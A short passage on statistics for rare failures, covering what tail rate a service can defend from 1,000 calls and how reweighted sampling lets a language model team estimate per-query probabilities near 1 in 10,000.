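Without a tail model, the service can defend a figure of 30 per 10,000. It can quote 9 per 10,000 if it also states that this figure relies on the GPD and that no errors between 38 minutes and an hour have been observed. None of these methods can show from 1,000 calls that fewer than 1 call in 10,000 misses by more than an hour.

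A language model team with 1,000 test queries can sample as many answers as its compute budget allows. With 500 reweighted answers per query, or 500,000 in total, it could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for each query with a tenth or less of the usual compute. This would remove much of the sampling noise that can create a false tail among the ten highest scores. A forecast for a million users' queries would still depend on those ten scores, so its interval would stay about as wide.
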